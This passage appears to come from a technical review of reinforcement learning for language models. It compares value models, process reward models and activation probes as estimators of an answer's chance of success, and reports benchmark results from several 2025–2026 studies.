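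Value models did no better in newer measurements. Wang and colleagues estimated the value at each of nine points in an answer from 128 continuations, then checked whether PPO's value model at least predicted if the value rose or fell between neighbouring points. It was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. Many of the true changes are probably small, so noise in the continuations accounts for some of the disagreement, but leaving out the noisiest comparisons changed similar results only slightly.

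### Two biases in long answers

PPO did especially badly when models wrote long chains of reasoning. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that a 32-billion-parameter model's answers became much shorter soon after PPO training began, and its accuracy fell. They attributed this to two biases in the value model.

One source of error was the value model's starting point, which was often a copy of a reward model. Reward models are trained to score complete answers at the last token, so they tend to give unfinished text low scores. Used as value estimates, these scores are too low at first and rise as the answer nears completion. Suppose the true value is 0.6 throughout an answer, but the estimates rise from 0.2 to 0.6. With λ = 1, the first token gets an average credit of 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 and the last token gets 0, although neither changed the chance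 of success. Yuan and colleagues argue that training therefore favoured early tokens, which made the answers shorter.

The other bias came from bootstrapping. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the final reward's weight in a token's training target shrinks by 5% for every token between that token and the reward. At a distance of 100 tokens the weight is 0.6%, and at 1,000 it is about 5 × 10⁻²³. The rest of the target comes from the value model's own estimates. Repeated updates can still carry the reward back to the early tokens, as they did in the corridor, but they also carry back the errors in those estimates.

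Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, corrects both biases. Before the main training, they freeze the policy and train the value model on the final rewards of the policy's answers. During the main training, the value model continues to learn from the full final reward (λ = 1), while they compute the policy's credit with a λ slightly below 1 to reduce noise. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% and VC-PPO solved 41.9%, or 29.4% when the policy also used λ = 1. Training the value model for 100 steps beforehand worked better than 50 or 150, possibly because it began to overfit with longer training.

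A follow-up by much of the same team, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives a λ of 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. A token's credit then depends mainly on changes in value over roughly the next 5% of the answer, whatever its length. VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. Its score fell to 11 without the preparation of the value model, 33 without the separate λ for the value model, and 45 without the adjustment for length. Removing any one of the other four changes, which didn't concern value estimation, left the score between 46 and 55.

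These results show that the repairs made training work, but they don't measure how accurate the value estimates were. The benefit may also depend on the setting. When Wang and colleagues ran VAPO on two smaller models with shorter answers, it did no better overall than ordinary PPO.

### Larger critics and critics that reason

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested whether value models were too small. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, using observed final rewards as targets. They trained each size ten times with different random seeds. To test the value models, they cut answers to 1,024 problems into 14,190 partial answers and had the policy finish each one 16 times.

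Value models of every size had similar errors, whereas wider critics were more accurate in Fu and colleagues' robot experiments. The error also varied sharply between seeds. The policy was fixed and the targets involved no bootstrapping, so neither policy changes nor bootstrapping can explain the failure.

Shan and colleagues draw their explanation from complexity theory. A standard value model computes its estimate in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have proved that transformers that work this way, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which constant-depth circuits can solve. The class P contains all problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input size, and most theorists believe that some of these problems lie outside TC⁰. Earlier work constructed decision tasks in which computing the value is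 as hard as any problem in P. If P and TC⁰ differ, no standard value model can represent the values in all these tasks, however many parameters it has.

A transformer that writes out intermediate reasoning can perform more steps in sequence, and with polynomially many steps it can solve every problem in P. Such reasoning may also help a critic evaluate maths, because judging whether a half-finished proof will succeed may require checking it line by line. But the theorem concerns specially constructed worst cases and doesn't show that the values of ordinary maths answers are hard to compute without intermediate reasoning. Real critics can also write only a limited amount of reasoning.

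Shan and colleagues therefore built critics that reason in text before giving a score from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10. The critic first imitates reasoning by GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and then learns by reinforcement. For an estimate v and a final reward r, it receives

1 − (r − v)²

This rewards accurate probability estimates. If the policy succeeds 70% of the time, an estimate of 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, while an estimate of 1 gets 0.70.

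These critics had lower errors than standard ones at every size. Their errors fell as size increased and varied much less between seeds. They also picked the better of two candidate steps 71.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a standard value model. With eight candidates, they picked the best one 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the standard model and 12.5% by chance.

Shan and colleagues tested generalization by applying critics trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems, to three other sets. Math500 is easier, the 2024 AIME is harder, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table shows mean squared errors, with the sets ordered by how far Shan and colleagues judged them to be from the training problems.

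| Problems | Reasoning critic | Standard critic | Reasoning critic's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (same kind as in training) | 0.053 | 0.067 | 20% |
| Math500 (easier maths) | 0.080 | 0.131 | 39% |
| 2024 AIME (harder maths) | 0.025 | 0.052 | 52% |
| GPQA (science) | 0.030 | 0.058 | 49% |

The reasoning critic's advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets, which suggests that it relied less on patterns specific to the training problems. But errors didn't rise steadily with the shift. They were largest on Math500 and smaller on AIME and GPQA than on the training collection. If a policy fails at nearly every problem in a set, a critic that always outputs a low number has a small error, so the smaller errors don't show that the critics were better at assessing the distant problems. Differences in error between sets partly reflect how much the true values vary within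 each set. On Math500, the standard critic's typical error was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 on familiar problems, so even a mild shift can increase error considerably.

The policy improved less than the value estimates did. Training with the reasoning critic gave an average score of 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.9% over three runs of VC-PPO. The reasoning critic's score came from a single run, and its training used more than twice as much computation as VC-PPO's.

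A standard value model can also improve without written reasoning, so limited computation isn't the whole problem. Wang and colleagues' method, TPPO, uses the fact that each token multiplies the odds of success by a ratio:

P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or a 75% chance. The logarithms of these ratios add up, so TPPO's value model outputs one number per token and converts the sum into a probability. With the policy held fixed, this raised accuracy in predicting the direction of change only from 50.7% to 52.7%. In full training of an 8-billion-parameter model, though, TPPO's average maths score was 45.9%, compared with 37.5% for PPO. So a value model can be much more useful in training and still be poor at identifying which individual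 steps helped.

### Whose success the model predicts

GPT-5 was a poor value model when Shan and colleagues simply asked it for estimates. Its mean squared error was 0.164, compared with 0.058 for a trained 8-billion-parameter critic. When the instructions gave the policy's size and average success rate, GPT-5's error fell to 0.129 and the critic's to 0.051.

The value of an unfinished answer depends on which policy continues it. A correct partial solution might lead to success 95% of the time with a strong policy and 20% with a weak one. A mistake may matter little if the policy usually corrects its mistakes. A strong model can judge whether the text so far is correct without information about which policy wrote it, but it can't predict the outcome without information about the tendencies and abilities of the policy that will finish it.

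The same dependence makes a value model go out of date as the policy learns. *V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by giving the value model a record of the policy's recent attempts at problems and their results. The model uses this record to predict the policy's success on a new problem, but only before the policy starts writing. The paper compares V₀ with an ordinary value model during the training of three policies, measuring how often each model ranked a problem the policy solved above one it failed. In the first pass through the data, the ordinary model was right 64–73% of the time and V₀ 88–89%. The gap narrowed later as the ordinary model improved.

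A value model trained on such records can learn a shortcut. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, the model can greatly reduce its error by outputting 0.8 or 0.2 regardless of the problem. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues also trained V₀ to rank pairs of problems attempted by the same policy. The policy's overall strength doesn't help with this ranking, because it raises or lowers both scores equally.

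### Training without a value model

Many developers now use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a similar method, which needs no value model. The policy writes several answers to each problem, and every token in an answer gets the same credit:

(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. A good step in an answer that later fails is therefore penalized as much as the mistake that made the answer wrong. Over many answers, good steps should still get a higher average advantage because they occur more often in correct ones. But a group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides no learning signal. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all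 eight answers fail in 66% of groups.

DeepSeek argued for GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final reward may be hard to predict from a partial answer. A value model also takes memory and computation, and PPO needs careful tuning. In DeepSeek's comparison, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was 0.95, but came close when it was 1.

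Values are still meaningful when a policy revises its work, though they are harder to predict. A partial answer with a mistake that the policy usually corrects has a high value. In the podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), OpenAI co-founder Sutskever said DeepSeek's argument showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and predicted that value functions would be useful. But he also said that a value function only makes things faster and that the same results are possible without one.

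Several experiments support the view that better value models are worth having. VAPO scored 60 on the AIME, compared with 50 for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. In *Let Credit Follow Computation*, Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026) argue that critics failed because their design didn't suit long answers, not because value learning is impossible for language models. In their tests, a standard critic predicted its targets worse than a constant. Their own critic reuses the policy's internal computations, and their method varies how much value passes back from each token to the one before. Over five seeds, the method reached 61.4%, compared with 53.8% for GRPO.

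However, that critic's output no longer estimates the probability of success. At most 90% of the value passes back at each token, so a certain success 100 tokens away adds less than 0.00003 to the target. Anyone who read the output as a probability would conclude that almost every answer was going to fail until it was nearly complete.

It isn't yet clear which approach is better, because the comparisons use different models and answer lengths, and the more accurate critics require more computation. Shan and colleagues estimate that their method used 4.5 times as much total computation as GRPO, so GRPO might have narrowed the gap with the same amount.

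A policy trained with GRPO has no critic for an observer to consult. The observer can instead spend compute sampling continuations, score each step with a process reward model (PRM), or try to read expected success from the policy's activations.

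## Process reward models outside the domain they were trained on

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a partly written solution and gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score can be either the probability that the step is correct or the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. Only the second is a value, so it depends on which language model finishes the solution.

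A wrong step can still be likely to lead to a correct final answer, for example when the model usually corrects its own mistakes. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) blamed several weaknesses of process reward models on training labels that confuse a step's correctness with its chance of leading to a correct answer.

### Labels from sampled continuations

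OpenAI's PRM800K dataset contains human judgments of 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems. Human labels are expensive, so many developers label steps automatically, using the method of Math-Shepherd, a 2024 project. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches that answer and 0 otherwise.

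Suppose the problem is to find the cost of 15 tickets at $12 each, minus a $20 discount. The answer is $160, but the solution so far contains the step 15 × 12 = 190. Of eight continuations, six correct the multiplication and reach 160, and two carry on to 170. The wrong step therefore gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. With a weaker model that never rechecks its work, the same step would get a label of 0. Both soft labels are reasonable estimates of the step's value under the model that produced them, but only the label of 0 marks the step as wrong.

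Hard labels can also fail to separate right steps from wrong ones. If a model recovers from a mistake only 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds and the mistake is labeled correct. If the model reaches the right answer from a correct step only 10% of the time, that step has the same chance of being labeled correct, and a 43% chance of being labeled wrong.

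Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, found that some steps people had marked wrong in PRM800K still led to correct answers. To address this, they divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare problem, and accept the step if the ratio is above 0.5. If the model in the ticket example solves the problem from scratch seven times in eight, the wrong step has a ratio of 0.75/0.875 = 0.86 and still passes. If only three of the eight continuations reached the correct answer, the ratio would be 0.43 and the step would fail. The method therefore catches mistakes that greatly reduce the success rate but misses those that the model easily corrects.

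### The Qwen comparison of labelling methods

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on three kinds of labels, which came from sampled continuations, a large language model that judged each step, and the people who labelled PRM800K. They tested the PRMs with best-of-8 and ProcessBench. In best-of-8, a language model writes eight solutions and the PRM picks one, which counts as a success if its final answer is right. In ProcessBench, the PRM must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that every step is correct. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM that accepts everything scores 0.

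| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human judgements | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The three PRMs rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 and on finding errors. The best-of-8 differences are small enough to be noise, but surprisingly, they did not reflect a 16-point gap in finding errors. None of the PRMs matched majority voting, which picks the most common of the eight answers and scored 66.2.

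Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, and language models often reach a right answer through faulty steps, especially on harder problems. A PRM that correctly rejects such a solution can therefore score lower in best-of-8. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, every publicly available PRM except the team's own located the error in less than 40% of cases on average. One trained on Math-Shepherd's data averaged 3.8%. Four PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions, which suggests that they mostly judged the answer.

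The right way to combine scores also depends on which of the two meanings they have. If each of three steps has an independent 0.8 chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.8³ = 0.51. But if 0.8 is the chance of eventual success, estimated after each step, the final chance of success is still 0.8, so multiplying the scores would be a mistake. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on sampled continuations did best when only the last score was used, while PRMs trained on the other two kinds of labels did better with the product or minimum of all the scores.

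To fix this, the team kept a solution for training only if the continuations and the judging model placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judging model's labels. The team released a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on data filtered this way, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 in best-of-8.

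### Errors that later steps repair

Both ProcessBench and PRM800K stop at the first error, but modern reasoning models often go back and fix their mistakes. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore score whether the solution so far contains an unresolved error. For each step, their model estimates a probability b that the step breaks a valid solution and a probability r that it repairs an invalid one. If p is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the new probability is

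p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

Suppose the solution so far is correct with probability p = 0.9. If the next step would break a correct solution with probability b = 0.8 and repair an incorrect one with probability r = 0.1, p falls to 0.19. If the step after that has b = 0.05 and r = 0.7 because it points out the mistake, p rises to 0.75. The intermediate probabilities are trained on human step labels, and the last one is trained on whether the final answer is correct.

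Gan and colleagues also compared an ordinary PRM trained on human step labels with a value model trained only on final outcomes. The PRM was much better at finding errors, scoring 56.6 on ProcessBench against the value model's 37.6, but the value model was better at guiding a search. The search kept the four most promising partial solutions at each stage and tried eight continuations of each. It solved 75.2% of problems from a standard competition set with the value model and 59.8% with the PRM. The two models had different training data, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, but each did better at the task that matches what its score means. The new method beat both, scoring 65.8 on ProcessBench and solving 78.6% of the problems when used in the search.

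Changing the model that writes the solutions can be as harmful as changing the subject. With solutions from five of six language models, the ordinary PRM's choices were more accurate than a single attempt. With the sixth, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the PRM's choices were right 46.0% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a single attempt. The value model reached 62.4% on the same solutions. R1-style reasoning contains many false starts and corrections, and a PRM trained on solutions labelled only up to the first error may handle these badly.

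### From school problems to olympiads

ProcessBench draws its problems from GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH (secondary-school competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiad problems). The table gives F1 scores from Zhang and colleagues, including scores for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that they simply asked to find the error.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
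|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen, sampled continuations | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen, filtered labels | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Olympiad solutions are harder for any model to check, so even o1-mini loses 11 points between the first column and the last. The PRM trained on human labels loses 24 points. The one trained on sampled continuations loses 54, starting ahead on GSM8K and ending far behind. The human labels in PRM800K cover only solutions to MATH problems, yet they carried over to olympiad problems much better than the automatic labels did. It is harder to say how far the PRM with filtered labels had to generalize, because its training problems came from a much larger collection.

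Part of the collapse on olympiad problems may occur because a score can mean either the chance of finishing the problem correctly or whether the step is correct. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on sampled continuations accepted only 41% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 91% on GSM8K. If a model has a 5% chance of finishing a problem after a correct step, a low score is an accurate value estimate, but ProcessBench counts it as a false alarm. A Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite problem, accepting 94% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but locating only 7% of the errors. When a solution had gone irreparably wrong, its scores were therefore far too high under either meaning.

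### PRMs that write out a judgement first

Most PRMs output a score directly. R-PRM (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first writes an analysis of the step, then answers yes or no to whether the step is correct. Its training data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which wrote analyses of steps from PRM800K. Only analyses whose verdict matched the human label were kept. A second round of training favoured analyses that led to the right verdict. The final score is the average probability of "yes" over ten analyses.

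One example problem is to find the smallest two-digit prime whose digits do not form a prime when reversed. The solution gives 23 without checking 19, which reverses to 91 = 7 × 13. Two PRMs that output scores directly gave this step 0.99 and 0.86, while R-PRM gave it 0.05.

The next table compares R-PRM with the Qwen PRM that was trained on the same human labels but outputs its score directly. Each cell gives the percentage of errors located, followed by the percentage of correct solutions accepted.

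| Problems | Direct score | R-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1 / 95.3 | 72.0 / 91.7 |
| MATH | 48.0 / 90.1 | 71.2 / 83.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7 / 87.3 | 60.2 / 67.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8 / 86.1 | 55.5 / 65.6 |

R-PRM finds many more errors at every level, but on olympiad problems it also rejects about a third of the correct solutions. Its F1 score is 12 to 16 points higher on each set, so writing out a judgement helps almost as much on familiar problems as on hard ones and does little to stop the decline in accuracy between them. Some of the gain may come from the larger model's analyses. The Qwen PRM with filtered labels scores higher overall without writing anything (73.5 against 70.4), so better labels can help as much as written reasoning. The critics described earlier also reason in text, but they train alongside a policy and learn to predict its success.

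### From mathematics to law and history

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested PRMs on MMLU-Pro, which contains college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 categories. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each question. Each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by the lowest score the PRM gave any of its steps. If three solutions with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 give answer A, and two with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 give answer B, then B wins by 1.7 to 0.7. A PRM that gave every solution the same score would reproduce ordinary majority voting, so a gain near zero over majority voting suggests that a PRM's scores add almost no useful information.

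The table gives the accuracy of majority voting and the points gained with three PRMs. The first two were trained only on PRM800K, one starting from a Qwen mathematics model and the other from a general Llama model. VersaPRM is the Llama-based PRM after further training on questions from all 14 categories.

| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen, maths only | Llama, maths only | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
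| Mathematics | 62.4 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Business | 61.3 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Engineering | 51.7 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Economics | 62.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Other | 55.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
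| Computer science | 55.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Biology | 75.4 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Health | 63.4 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 |

Each subject has at most 150 questions, so one percentage point is only one or two questions, and the order of the smaller gains means little. But training on mathematics clearly helped the PRMs in physics and chemistry, where many steps are calculations, and hardly helped in law, philosophy or history. When the maths-only PRMs picked the solution without any voting, they did no better than majority voting in any group of subjects outside mathematics.

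VersaPRM was trained on different questions from the same fields it was tested on, so its gains show that a PRM can learn these fields but don't show transfer to new ones. To check that the PRM hadn't just become used to multiple-choice questions, Zeng and colleagues trained one version on only the mathematics questions and another on an equally large random sample from all the subjects. The version trained on the mixed sample did better both inside and outside mathematics.

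A PRM also seems to need knowledge of the subject, for example to detect a step that misstates a legal rule. A version of VersaPRM built on the Qwen mathematics model did worse than the one built on Llama, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge.

A larger Llama model labeled the steps for this training, with the correct answer to each question included in its prompt. In a manual check, Zeng and colleagues agreed with 83% of its judgments that a solution was entirely correct. When they removed the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, agreement on these solutions fell to 7%. The step labels therefore probably depend partly on the outcome, even though they didn't come from sampled continuations.

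### From mathematics to logic

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label steps without sampling continuations. They measure how much a step changes the probability that a language model gives to the right answer and to several wrong ones:

gain(x) = log p(x | problem, step) − log p(x | problem)

label = gain(right answer) − average gain(wrong answers)

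If a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of a wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.1, the label is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. The label measures progress towards the right answer, so it is closer to a change in value than to a judgement of whether the step is correct. A flawed step that happens to mention the right answer can get a high label.

The choice of labels used to train a process reward model (PRM) on mathematics affects how well it works in logic. Lee and colleagues trained PRMs on GSM8K and MATH problems, with either new labels or labels from sampled continuations, and used them to pick the best of eight solutions on three tests of logical reasoning. With the new labels, accuracy was 59.6% on FOLIO, 37.7% on LogiQA 2.0 and 32.1% on LogicNLI. With labels from sampled continuations, it was 54.2%, 33.4% and 25.4%.

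These results don't show that either PRM was better than none, since the comparison includes neither majority voting nor a single attempt. A PRM trained on random labels for every step after the first scored 42.9%, 24.5% and 24.5% in the same comparison, but it is a poor substitute for a baseline with no PRM because it may have picked worse solutions than chance would. In mathematics, it tended to rank wrong steps above right ones.

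### Lucky guesses

A PRM that mostly judges the final answer should give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer by accident. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* with solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. They checked the final answers automatically and had human raters judge the steps with the help of calculators and code execution. They then scored the solutions with R-PRM and with the Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K.

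R-PRM's scores followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Solutions that reached the right answer through flawed steps scored about as well as sound solutions, and solutions with mostly valid reasoning but a wrong answer scored almost as badly as those that were wrong throughout. R-PRM's written analyses were therefore not enough to separate sound reasoning from lucky guesses.

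Some of the difference may come from measurement, since checking an answer automatically is less noisy than rating several steps, and noise weakens a correlation. The programming tasks were also outside the PRMs' training domain. But the result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that most PRMs overlook faulty steps in solutions with correct answers.

These scores would be appropriate for a value model, because a finished solution has a value of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the steps that led there. But both PRMs learned from human judgements of whether steps were correct, and their scores still tracked the outcome. An observer therefore cannot determine what a PRM's score means from the kind of training labels alone. To use the score as a value, the observer has to compare it with the results of continuations sampled from the model that is writing the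 solution.

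## Probes that read expected success from a language model's activations

Value models and PRMs work from the text of an answer, while a probe works from the activations of the language model writing it. Each layer of the language model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some quantity from hidden states while the language model stays unchanged. If the hidden states contain information about the policy's chance of success, a probe can extract it with almost no extra computation.

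### Training a probe

To train a value probe, researchers let the language model attempt many problems, record its success rate on each, and store the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the prompt. A linear probe then predicts

V = w · h + b

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to minimize the squared error on the recorded success rates plus a penalty on large weights. If each target is a single success or failure, they usually fit a logistic regression instead, which turns the weighted sum of activations plus b into a probability.

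A probe can fail on new problems for two reasons. The model's hidden states may represent unfamiliar problems differently, so that the probe's weights no longer work. The probe may also have learned a correlate of success. Suppose a model solves 90% of arithmetic problems and 30% of geometry problems, and the data contain equally many of each. A probe that detects only the subject and outputs 0.9 or 0.3 is perfectly calibrated on these data. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure (with ties counting half), is 0.81, against 0.5 for chance. But it gives hard and easy geometry problems the same score, and its output for an algebra problem could be anything.

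Before the answer begins, a problem's value is how easy the problem is for this policy. Its difficulty for people, its length and its topic are different quantities that can correlate with success and so act as proxies for it.

### A probe in place of a critic

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reinforcement learning method called POISE. Like PPO and GRPO, POISE compares each answer's reward with the expected reward for the problem, but it takes the expected reward from a linear probe. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the probe has 5,123 inputs, made up of the average hidden state over the last ten tokens of the prompt, the same average for the reasoning, and three measures of how uncertain the model was about its next tokens.

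These inputs depend on an answer, so they can't safely be used to judge the same answer. A probe that recognized every correct answer would predict each answer's reward exactly, which would leave an advantage of 0 and nothing to learn from. POISE therefore samples two answers to each problem and uses the prediction from each as the baseline for the other's reward. It averaged 50.1% on seven maths competitions, while a version that used each answer's own states averaged 40.7%.

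On held-out problems from one maths dataset, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the average result of eight attempts, compared with 0.68 for a separately trained value model as large as the policy. The probe had the smaller average error in 16 of 20 policy-dataset pairings. However, it saw a finished attempt as well as the problem, while the value model saw only the problem. In a similar test with restricted inputs, the correlation was 0.57 with the prompt's hidden states alone, 0.78 with token uncertainty alone and 0.83 with all the inputs, so most of the accuracy was available without hidden states.

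Training with POISE gave an average score of 58.1% on 17 benchmarks, compared with 57.2% for PPO and 56.8% for DAPO. The probe's accuracy stayed about the same as the policy improved, but Choi and colleagues refitted the probe at every step on recent answers. In the prediction tests, they also trained a new probe for each policy and dataset. Their results show that a probe can be fitted in many domains, but they do not show that a probe fitted in one domain works in another.

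### Predicting success before the first token

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They compared the probes with two predictors based only on the question's text, namely its length and its word frequencies. The table gives AUROCs on maths problems for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. The model answered each problem by majority vote over five attempts.

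| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe and the text predictors all get worse as the model reasons for longer. The probe's lead over the predictor based on word frequencies shrinks only from 0.10 to 0.06. Much of the decline may therefore be because the remaining failures are harder to predict from the question by any method. With long reasoning, success may also depend more on what the model writes after the probe reads its activations.

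The nonlinear probe's result at high effort suggests that the activations still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't use. A second test, on about 3,000 problems from the AMC, an American school competition, didn't confirm this. The rank correlation with the model's success rate at high effort was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe may have overfitted, since there were only 640 training problems.

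The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on students' results. At high effort, a linear probe predicted these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83, about twice the correlation for predicting the model's own success. The success probe wasn't simply measuring human difficulty, even though that was much easier to predict. Its scores predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did at every level of effort.

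Lugoloobi and colleagues used these predictions to choose among five model configurations for each problem. They matched the strongest configuration's score of 92% on a standard maths set at about 70% lower cost.

For programming, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe predicts whether the first attempt passes with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. The paper also tests a probe after removing the linear effect of length from every hidden-state dimension. But length is a weak baseline for code. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' programming tests, a predictor based on word frequencies scored 0.86 for one model, compared with 0.91 for the probe, and slightly beat the probe for another model, with 0.83 compared with 0.81.

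### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, investigated which parts of the hidden state encode expected success. They trained a small two-layer network on the hidden state by TD learning to predict the final reward, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The network's AUROC barely changed even when less than 1% of the inputs remained. They call these remaining coordinates "value neurons".

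Predictions made before the answer begins are modestly accurate. Their average AUROC over four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the confidence the models stated when asked. For the smallest model, question length did better on both benchmarks. The 0.67 average uses the best number of remaining inputs in each case, so it may overstate their accuracy.

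A second probe predicts how much each paragraph of an answer changes the chance of success. Its predictions had an average rank correlation across layers of only 0.28 with changes measured from continuations, even though Xu and colleagues left out changes of 0.3 or less. Still, using the best layer's probe to choose among four continuations at each paragraph raised average accuracy to 72.3%, from 66.1% with random choices.

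### From predicting success to representing value

A probe may predict success even if the model doesn't represent its own prospects, because the question alone may be enough to make the prediction. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, fitted a linear model to the output of a separate, small network that turns a prompt into 1,024 numbers. The linear model had no access to the answering models' activations, but it explained 46% to 59% of the variance in the average reward that each of five language models earned. It explained less within single categories of prompt, down to 19% for one model on maths. The rewards came from a learned reward model and didn't measure correctness alone, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those above.

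To provide evidence that a model has an internal value estimate, a probe should outperform a strong predictor that uses only the text. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probe with a predictor based on word frequencies, which is a fairly demanding comparison. Xu and colleagues' only text-based comparison was question length. Choi and colleagues' value model also used the problem text, but it had less information than the probe.

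Another control is to shuffle the success labels and retrain the probe. With 5,123 inputs and the 4,096 training examples in Choi and colleagues' prediction tests, a linear probe without a penalty could fit even random labels perfectly. On held-out problems, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. If it does better, information has probably leaked from the test set. None of the three main studies lists this control. It wouldn't detect reliance on topic, because shuffling also breaks the link between topic and success, but shuffling labels only within each topic would. In the arithmetic and geometry example, the probe would still score 0.81 after a within-topic shuffle, which would show that it had learned only the topic.

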